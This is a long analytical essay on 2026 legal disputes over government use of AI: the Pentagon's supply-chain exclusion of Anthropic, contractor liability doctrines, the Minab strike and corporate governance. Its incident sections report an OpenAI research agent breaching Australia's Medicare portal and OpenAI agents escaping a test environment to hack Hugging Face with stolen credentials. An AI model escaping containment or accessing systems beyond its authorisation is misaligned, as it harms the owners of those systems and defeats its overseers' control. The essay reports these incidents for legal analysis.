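In the second case, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in how the department obtained AI during a war. The court did not decide at that stage whether the exclusion was legal, but its refusal kept Anthropic out of defence work throughout the litigation.

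At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the department could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The majority's main holding was that a supply chain risk under the 2018 law requires no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) sets out the dictionary definitions the majority used. To "manipulate" a product can mean to arrange, operate or control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function can mean to decline to allow it. On these definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse something. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble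 intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association, sharply criticises the ruling and was among the groups that filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Anthropic argued, as it had successfully in San Francisco, that it can't interfere with Claude after delivery. The majority replied that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The department will need new versions, and Anthropic's choices shape each one during training. This is a better argument than Michael's original claim about a remote shutdown, because Anthropic really does train each version. But every AI developer trains its own models, so training can explain how Anthropic could restrict the department, but not why the department should fear Anthropic more than OpenAI or Google. To show that, the majority needed evidence about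 Anthropic in particular, such as its refusal to allow all lawful uses and an executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in an overseas operation.

The majority was also more forgiving about procedure. Hegseth had invoked the exception for urgent national security interests and skipped the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires. The judges held that any error was harmless because they saw no reason to think an earlier hearing would have helped. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, the company had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind. The judges rejected the constitutional due process claim because the need for speed justified hearing from the company afterwards. On less intrusive measures, they accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude.

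This treatment of the notice question is hard to reconcile with a ruling the same court had issued five weeks earlier in a case brought by Hesai, which the department had listed as a Chinese military company. Lin's order quotes that ruling's statement that a court "cannot presume" that a chance to respond before the decision became final would have made no difference. Anthropic did get a later chance to respond, but by then Hegseth had publicly called his decision final, which probably made him less willing to reverse it.

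### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. A general term at the end of a list usually takes its meaning from the words before it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as covering only intentionally subversive acts carried out by deceptive means. She thought the legislative history supported this reading because it showed a concern with "nefarious actors". In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

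She also pointed out that if manipulation includes openly limiting how a product works, as the majority defined it, a supplier that can enforce an unwelcome restriction is certain to manipulate the product, not just at risk of doing so. Any company that replaced Anthropic would then have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

Henderson's argument is stronger than the majority's, though the text gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that the other items don't require malice. In 2018 it also chose "any person" and "manipulate", eight years after writing "adversary" and "subvert" in the older law, and courts normally assume that different words have different meanings. But the majority's definition covers so much normal behaviour that it hardly limits the secretary. Most commercial software has licence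 terms that don't allow certain uses, and Congress seems unlikely to have covered ordinary licensing in a law against sabotage without mentioning it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

### Criticism or refusal

Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252. The two courts were interpreting different definitions, so their readings can differ without contradicting each other. They were also reviewing different measures. Lin considered a designation, a government-wide ban and a secondary boycott, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion of Claude from one department's supply chain.

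The rulings conflict on motive. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company because of its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because of that advocacy. Lin had found that refusal alone would not have led to the measures before her. Yet Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and Michael's memorandum was the main justification for each.

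The evidence suggests that Anthropic's refusal of the term explains its exclusion from the department's supply chain fairly well, and that its public criticism explains the broader measures. A company that refused the same term but never spoke to a reporter would probably have lost its contract, and perhaps its place in the supply chain too. Hegseth's January memorandum required the term in every AI contract, and he threatened to designate Anthropic if it refused. The majority's account of the exclusion is therefore plausible. But Hegseth seems much less likely to have forbidden every military contractor to trade with a company that had stayed silent, and the president seems much less likely to have expelled it from agencies that had no dispute with it.

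But this division doesn't fully justify the narrower measure. The department could have excluded Anthropic by not buying from it, without labelling it a security risk. Michael's memorandum lists the company's public statements among the reasons for that label, and nobody can test the government's claim about a silent company, because no supplier is known to have held out without speaking publicly. News reports also said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began using Anthropic's Mythos in April. The removal order allowed time to phase out existing products, but starting to use a new one is hard to reconcile with the claim that its supplier threatens national security.

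Both approaches can be abused. Lin treated Anthropic's explanations of its restrictions, both private and public, as protected speech. Suppliers usually give reasons when they refuse a term, so one could try to turn any failed negotiation into a constitutional claim. It would still have to prove the government's motive, and few officials will reveal their motives as openly as Hegseth did. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, an official who wants to punish a critic can demand a term the critic is known to oppose and then cite the refusal. A court could guard against this by asking whether the official required the same term of everyone and whether the penalty went beyond what the refusal could justify. The department's policy did cover all AI suppliers, but its penalty is hard to justify by the refusal alone.

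### What the rulings allow

Both rulings leave the department free to choose another supplier and to buy only from suppliers that allow any lawful use. The September ruling also lets it keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The department may not enforce Hegseth's secondary boycott. The agencies covered by Lin's injunction may not carry out the president's directive, but they can still choose another model for ordinary reasons.

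Anthropic may keep its two restrictions and continue to defend them in public. It may sell to civilian agencies and private customers, including defence contractors that use Claude for other work, but it cannot supply the department while the section 4713 exclusion stands. Lin had no power to lift that exclusion because Congress had reserved that power for the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic could win almost completely in Lin's court and remain a designated supply chain risk. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion in April and then upheld it.

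Contractors were less certain about the details. During the district court case, the Justice Department said that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But that assurance was about the designation Lin later set aside. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in April that the surviving designation blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Careful contractors will probably avoid using Claude in any work for the department.

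Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the appeal ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. That would be strange, since the majority insisted that Anthropic's speech had nothing to do with its exclusion. But suppliers' lawyers will also have read Michael's memorandum, which may make them more cautious.

### The appeals

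The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not seek an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about retaliation, two appeals courts will have drawn opposite conclusions about the government's motives, which might make the Supreme Court more likely to hear the dispute.

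On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes four arguments in the petition. Anthropic contends that the majority's definition gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth justified skipping notice with one conclusory sentence. It also argues that American companies now get less procedural protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations", which the court's earlier decisions entitle to notice and a chance to respond unless the government shows a specific need to withhold notice. Finally, it argues that the majority overlooked the department's own words in finding no retaliation.

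The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant few such requests. Still, a dissent and a recent decision that points the other way on the issue of notice make this petition stronger than most.

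The effect of any reversal would depend on its grounds. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading of the statute, the exclusion would have no legal basis. If it found only that Anthropic should have had notice, it might leave the exclusion in place while the department repeated the process, as the court did for Hesai in August. Hegseth could then hear Anthropic's objections properly and exclude the company again.

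## Who answers when a government's use of a model harms someone

Anthropic could sue the Department of War because the department had acted against it directly. People whom a government harms while using a model are in a weaker position. They have no contract with the agency or the supplier, and may never learn that a model was involved. If they sue, the government can argue that it hasn't consented to be sued, and the supplier can argue that it only did what the government asked. If both defenses succeed, the people harmed get no compensation from either.

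### Suing the government

Sovereign immunity means nobody can sue a government for damages without its consent. The US government gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people recover damages for the negligence of federal employees much as they could from a private employer. But the act's exceptions cover many of the ways a model is likely to hurt someone.

The widest exception protects official choices that involve policy judgment, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Suppose a benefits agency's fraud-detection model wrongly flags a disabled man, who loses his payments and then his home. He can usually appeal and get the payments restored. Compensation for the home is harder to get, because the agency will say that adopting the model and deciding how closely to check it were policy choices. He would have a better case if a clerk had ignored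 a rule requiring a human to review every flag, because employees have no discretion to disobey a mandatory rule.

Other exceptions bar claims that arise from combat in wartime and claims that arise in a foreign country, and a 1950 Supreme Court ruling prevents soldiers from suing the government over injuries suffered during service. People hurt by military uses of AI therefore have little hope of recovering damages from the government, which gives them a strong reason to sue the supplier.

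### Suppliers that followed instructions

A company building dikes on the Missouri River for the federal government washed away 95 acres of a family's farm. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the company wasn't liable because it had only carried out the government's will. A contractor loses this protection if it exceeds its authority or if the government had no power to grant that authority.

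Contractors came to describe *Yearsley* as "derivative sovereign immunity", as if the government's immunity passed to them. The Supreme Court rejected that view in February 2026 in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (reproduced by FindLaw). Detainees at a private immigration detention centre that GEO runs in Colorado said GEO made them clean common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and paid them a dollar a day for other work. The trial judge found that the government hadn't told GEO in its contract to adopt these rules. GEO wanted to appeal at once, as defendants with immunity from suit often can. All nine justices agreed it had to wait until the case was over, because *Yearsley* provides a defence to liability, not a right to avoid trial.

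An AI company that can't appeal early is more likely to have to hand over its records of how it trained and tested its model. This matters to an outsider suing the company, since the company holds most of those records.

The *Yearsley* defence is a poor fit for the ordinary sale of a model. A contract term allowing any lawful use authorises officials to use the model, but it doesn't direct the supplier to build it in a particular way. The defence would fit better if the supplier's own staff ran the system and set it to flag more people because officials told them to. Even then, it would fail if the officials had no legal power to give that instruction, so a supplier that relies on a customer's view of the law takes on some of the risk that the customer is wrong.

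### *Boyle* and its three conditions

The government contractor defence comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia Beach in 1983 but drowned inside the aircraft. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000 from the manufacturer. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, sent the case back to the appeals court and held that state law can't make a contractor pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

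1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The first two conditions are meant to ensure that an official, and not merely the contractor, considered the feature that caused the harm. Designing a weapon involves trading safety against combat effectiveness, and the majority didn't want juries to second-guess officials' choices by making suppliers pay damages for them. The majority added the duty to warn because a supplier would otherwise have a reason to keep quiet about risks that might lose it the contract.

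Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the required approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. Some lower courts have since required a real review, which answers part of his objection. He also thought the defence far too broad, and the Court has recently moved somewhat toward that view.

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a soldier sued a military contractor over a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for the contractor's subcontractor, and the Army blamed the contractor's poor supervision. A lower court barred the suit because it arose from combat activities under military command. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, six to three, holding that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct at issue. A contractor that departed from its instructions is therefore not protected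 just because it was working in a war zone.

### Applying *Boyle* to a general-purpose model

A developer would struggle most with the requirement of precise specifications. In *Boyle*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. Their hatches may happen to open outwards, but the order doesn't show that the government cared about that. An agency that buys a commercial AI model by name is in much the same position. Nobody, not even the developer, specifies how the model will answer each question, because its behaviour comes from training.

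The developer's best reply is that officials tested the model. The Department of War tested each version of Claude before approving it, and *Boyle* doesn't require the government to have drafted the design itself. But officials can approve a finished product after a set of tests without considering the flaw that later hurts someone. An official who knows that a model sometimes invents facts may not have considered the possibility that it would invent one about a particular building.

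Specifications do more to support the developer's defence when the customer asks for something unusual, such as Claude Gov's special training for classified material. If officials had reviewed that training in detail and the training itself caused an injury, the defence might apply. It probably wouldn't cover an error that the commercial model would also have made.

An agency might try to solve the problem by specifying results, for example that a model must identify protected buildings correctly 99 times in 100. This resembles another example in *Boyle*, where the government specifies how much an air conditioner must cool but not how to build it. The manufacturer can then satisfy both the contract and a state's safety rules, so it has no defence. A developer would have a stronger defence if officials had knowingly accepted the one per cent error rate because they needed faster analysis,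 since that is a choice between safety and effectiveness. If the contract instead required the model never to mistake a school for a military site, any such mistake would itself show that the product didn't conform to its specification.

The duty to warn is easier to meet, because it covers only dangers the supplier knows about. A general notice that models make mistakes may not be enough if the company has test results showing a specific failure. Amodei's emails explaining how Claude fails come much closer to meeting the duty. Officials treated the emails as part of an attempt to interfere, but in a later lawsuit they could help Anthropic, or at least make it hard for the department to say it wasn't warned.

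The defence may also not cover AI that a company provides as a service. Lawyers at Wiley explain in *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* that courts disagree about whether *Boyle* extends to services, and that the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has generally limited it to military equipment. A model that runs in the developer's cloud looks more like a service than like the military helicopter in *Boyle*.

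None of this automatically makes the developer liable. The injured person must still prove that the model was defective, that the developer owed them a duty of care, and that the defect caused the harm even though an official read the output and decided what to do. The defence can defeat a claim even when all of that is true. It also gives suppliers an awkward incentive to let officials dictate the design, since a company gets more protection the more closely they do so.

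### The Defense Production Act's protection

The Defense Production Act gives companies that must fill priority orders a separate defence. Nobody is liable for damages that result "directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the act, even if a court later declares the order invalid.

It's unclear how far this immunity goes. Chemical companies acting under such orders made Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military used in Vietnam, and later paid to settle veterans' claims. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse them, because the act provides immunity but doesn't require repayment. The government also argued that the immunity protects companies only from claims by customers whose deliveries the order delays, but the Court didn't decide that point.

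If Hegseth had used the act in February to obtain Claude without its two restrictions, Anthropic could have argued that any harm from a newly permitted use resulted from complying with the act. That argument would be weaker if the harm came from an error Claude would also have made under the old contract.

### When the Constitution binds a company

The US Constitution restrains governments, and it binds a private company only when the company counts as a "state actor". Courts may treat a company as one if it performs a function that has traditionally belonged only to government, if officials compel or strongly encourage the conduct at issue, or if it acts jointly with them. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a doctor who treated prisoners under contract was a state actor because the state owed prisoners medical care and had delegated that duty to him.

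To decide whether a private company counts as a state actor, judges ask whether the state was responsible for the particular act that caused the harm. Working mainly for the government isn't enough. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), a private school that in some years got more than 90 per cent of its money from public funds had dismissed staff who criticised it. The Supreme Court held that the school wasn't a state actor, since public officials had played no part in the dismissals.

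A supplier therefore seldom becomes a state actor by selling a tool. If police use an AI model to search someone's messages unlawfully, the police have conducted the search. The developer would be much closer to joint action if its staff ran the searches and sent officers a list of suspects. This makes it difficult for a company to supervise its customer. OpenAI's cleared staff and control over its own cloud give it a better chance of noticing abuse, but if officials persuaded the company to use that access to pick out people for them, it would be taking part.

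Even a successful argument may bring no money. A civil rights statute of 1871 lets people sue companies that violate their constitutional rights while acting for a state or city. No equivalent statute covers companies acting for the federal government, and in *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001) the Supreme Court refused to create such a claim against private companies.

### The school in Minab

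On 28 February 2026, the day after Anthropic's deadline expired, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. That day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children were killed.

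Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that they named flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing factors. The headline overstates AI's role, since AI is only one item on the list. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the targeting system supplied by Palantir, had recommended the school site as a target. If so, Maven contributed to the error, but it may have repeated a mistake already in the military's data. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but the inquiry's findings were still unpublished.

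The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that the military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. Members of Congress demanded the results in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon still hadn't released the results by 26 November.

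Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His uncertainty is believable, because Anthropic couldn't see how the military used its model on classified networks. But without that information, the company can't explain to anyone what its product did, however a court might rule on its liability.

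If the parents of a child who died at the school sued in an American court, the exceptions for combat and for foreign countries would very probably defeat a claim against the government. Arguing that Palantir or Anthropic was a state actor wouldn't help them, because the Supreme Court holds that foreigners outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution.

The parents could still bring an ordinary negligence claim against Palantir. If they challenged the choice of target, Palantir would answer that the military made that choice, and *Hencely* supports that answer. They would have a better chance if they could show a flaw in the software, such as a failure to warn analysts that an image was years old. Palantir would then rely on *Boyle*, and may be in a stronger position than the developer of a general-purpose model, because the military has been developing Maven since 2017 and could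 have specified such features in detail.

A claim against Anthropic would need evidence of what Claude produced and whether anyone relied on it. The government could withhold that evidence as a state secret, and courts sometimes dismiss cases that can't proceed without it. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, on this ground. The men who sued had accused the company of planning flights for the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners.

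Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, warned that suits over combat would lead to demands for sensitive documents and questioning of commanders. His concern applies strongly to Minab, where a trial would have to examine why officers trusted the target. Congress could settle the matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress has already shielded contractors who carry out atomic weapons tests, and could pass a similar law for combat or limit contractors' protection further. A law shielding contractors would be easier to defend if it also compensated the people who could no longer sue.

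### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

When a supplier's own system causes the harm, the supplier can't blame a government instruction. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The company said its review found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

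The government made the breach public two weeks later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that nobody was believed to have lost personal information "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He described the incident in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

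OpenAI may have known about the breach for only part of the 12 weeks before the notice, though failing to notice it for most of that time would itself be a serious fault. The government may have caused some of the later delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that show delays in Canberra.

Australia had ways to respond that the Minab families lack. It could investigate, change its laws, refuse to buy from OpenAI and complain to the company's chief executive in person. Going to court would be harder. Hacking offences usually require intent, which is hard to show when nobody told the agent to break in. A negligence claim normally requires a measurable loss, and Albanese called the direct effects minor. So far, OpenAI has mainly faced public criticism and the prospect of stricter rules, which Australia was planning, Information Age reported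 in November.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California went to court over a more damaging incident. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and announced an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court.

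According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and blog posts. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately ran tests without safeguards that it includes in its public models, and ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

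OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. A problem shared by other laboratories is a good argument for rules that cover all of them, but a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI knew its own test environment was unsafe.

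One of the state's two legal theories relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta is asking for changes to OpenAI's conduct, repayment of money people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. Eighty violations would cost $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But courts can count violations in other ways, such as treating each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

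The other theory is public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that endangers the community. A California court applied it in 2017 to companies that had promoted lead paint they knew was dangerous, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend it to opioid marketing. OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company isn't an injury to the public. California answers that the same testing practices put critical infrastructure at risk, and that it shouldn't have to wait for a worse accident.

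OpenAI also sells to the Department of War, but that gives it no general protection from California. In *Hencely*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that states may regulate federal contractors like any other company unless Congress has passed a law to the contrary. It cited a case from the Second World War in which a state's minimum milk prices applied to a dairy supplying an army camp. OpenAI might have a defence if a federal contract required a testing practice that California wanted to stop. A California order to monitor its test agents more closely would create no such conflict, even if it delayed a model the Pentagon was waiting for.

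## Boards: what directors owe when the government is a customer

In its lawsuit, California asks a court to judge OpenAI's testing practices after the damage. Directors are supposed to question such practices beforehand. They can also overrule the chief executive on whether to accept a government's terms. Anthropic, OpenAI's business arm and Google's parent, Alphabet, are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware law mostly determines what their directors owe and to whom.

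Directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders. They must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves (the duty of loyalty). They owe no such duties to a customer such as a defence ministry, though the ministry can enforce its contract with the company.

### Three rules from the Delaware courts

Directors may not make the company break the law for profit. In 2011, a Delaware judge considered claims that Massey Energy's managers had put coal production ahead of safety law before an explosion killed 29 miners. He wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". A board therefore can't defend a deliberate violation by showing that the fines cost less than compliance.

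Directors must also try to oversee the company's central legal risks. Lawyers call a lawsuit over this duty a *Caremark* claim, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company. The best-known recent example, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), concerned Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. Three people died after a listeria outbreak in its products, and a stockholder sued. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular way of hearing about it. Managers reported to the board on operations, and the company nominally complied with federal food rules, but in the Delaware Supreme Court's view neither fact showed that the board itself was monitoring food safety (Gibson Dunn, 2019).

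Directors must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set up a reasonable system of monitoring and reporting, according to the court's standard as quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). Few plaintiffs can prove that directors didn't even try. According to Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019), plaintiffs must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their jobs or ignored obvious warnings. Showing that honest directors set up a system that later failed is not enough.

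For most other decisions, courts apply the business judgment rule. They presume that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and for the company's benefit, and they don't ask whether the decision was wise. A stockholder has to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the directors had a personal stake in the outcome.

### Accepting or refusing a contract

These rules leave a board largely free to accept or refuse a government contract. Anthropic estimated that its refusal in February put billions of dollars of revenue at risk. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. An investor might call the refusal a terrible decision, but a court would ask only how the directors reached it. The directors could justify refusing by citing the risk of a fatal error, the chance that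 staff would resign, or the value of the company's reputation to other customers. Directors who accepted the term Anthropic refused because they wanted the revenue would get the same protection.

The rule against breaking the law matters more after a contract is signed. Signing an any-lawful-use term breaks no law, because the term authorises only lawful uses. But suppose the company's lawyers tell the board that an agency is using the model for illegal surveillance and that the company would break the law by continuing to supply it. The directors can't continue, even if the contract is profitable. If the lawyers say the question is unsettled, the directors probably can continue, because the rule concerns knowing violations and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on expert advice. They would have less protection if they relied on a secret government opinion that nobody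 at the company had read.

The same rule limits how directors can resist a government order. Anthropic's directors could have challenged the June export-control order in court, but they couldn't have ignored it on the ground that Fable would earn more than the fines.

The oversight duty probably applies strictly to frontier AI companies. *Marchand* added two factors for judges to consider, according to the law review note *Marchand v. Barnhill's Impact on the Duty of Oversight*: whether the company has a single line of business and whether it is heavily regulated. Anthropic and OpenAI resemble Blue Bell in having a single line of business. They face far fewer rules than a food manufacturer, but the number is growing. Export controls can apply to their models, California requires them to report serious safety incidents, and GSA's new clause gives suppliers seven days to report a material weakening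 of a model's guardrails. A board repeats Blue Bell's mistake if it hears about government revenue every quarter but never asks who files those reports.

California's allegation that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times is the kind of warning that could support a *Caremark* claim if the directors knew about it, understood that it created a legal problem and did nothing. But Delaware judges have been reluctant to apply the doctrine to directors who merely misjudged a business risk. If a model gives bad advice to a general and no law forbids it, stockholders would struggle to hold the board liable.

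### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both public benefit corporations, a form that Delaware created in 2013. Directors of an ordinary corporation have traditionally had a duty to maximise stockholder value, as Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) explains. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, the board of a public benefit corporation must instead balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term.

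The statute sets no geographical limit on whose interests count. If a military uses Claude to choose targets, people living nearby are arguably among those whose interests Anthropic's board must consider. But they can't enforce that requirement, because under the statute directors owe no duty to people outside the company on the basis of the public benefit or of being affected by the company's conduct. Only stockholders who together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue over how directors balance these interests. In a listed company, holding shares worth $2 million is enough if that is less.

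Listing on a stock exchange lets far more stockholders sue. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October, gave Anthropic an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, plaintiffs would need about $30 billion of stock to sue while the company is private, but only $2 million after it lists, which one wealthy individual or a small charity's endowment could hold. A campaign group could also buy enough stock to sue, but it would have to sue as a stockholder.

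Such a lawsuit would also be hard to win. The law treats directors as having done their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and didn't make a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors' failure to balance competing interests doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty when they had no conflict. A company can therefore protect them from paying damages, and a successful plaintiff would mostly get an order requiring the board to reconsider.

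The form obliges directors to consider the harm a contract could do, but almost never to refuse the contract. If a board approved the sale of a targeting model after a ten-minute call, without seeing any test results, a stockholder could argue that the decision was uninformed, and a judge might agree. The directors could then read the results, discuss the civilians at risk and approve the same contract. A court could stop them only if no sensible person would make that choice, which would be very difficult to show with several competitors selling to the same ministry.

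Anthropic's corporate form is more valuable for what it permits directors to do than for what it requires of them. Google's directors can also turn down a weapons contract, but if someone challenges them, they are safer giving a reason connected to stockholder value. Anthropic's directors can say openly that they gave up money to protect other people. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says the form "allows" the board to pursue the company's mission alongside profit, while Anthropic told prospective investors in 2026 that it is "required" to balance them. Both descriptions are right, because the board must balance the two but is almost entirely free to choose the result.

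That freedom may still lower Anthropic's share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's status, particularly if that status became prominent again, as it arguably had in the Pentagon dispute.

### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Because the law gives directors so much discretion, it matters who chooses them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, describes that power as divided between two holders of special shares that pay their owners nothing.

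The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees are supposed to be independent and to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and one empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists that advises the government on national security. Fontaine and Stubbs presumably understand a defence ministry's needs better than most trustees would, but they also have professional reasons to stay on good terms with it.

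The founders' share, Class F, will belong to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Issuing new stock can't reduce that percentage. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public stockholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

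Suppose the Department of War offered Anthropic a new contract on the terms it refused in February. The decision could pass through several hands:

1. Amodei and his managers would negotiate, as they did before.
2. The board could tell them to accept or refuse, and could dismiss Amodei if he disobeyed.
3. If the Trust disagreed with the board, it could replace the directors it had elected. It couldn't sign or reject the contract itself, since, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out, it has no authority over daily management or strategy.
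4. Public stockholders could propose a vote on the matter, but the founders could defeat it.

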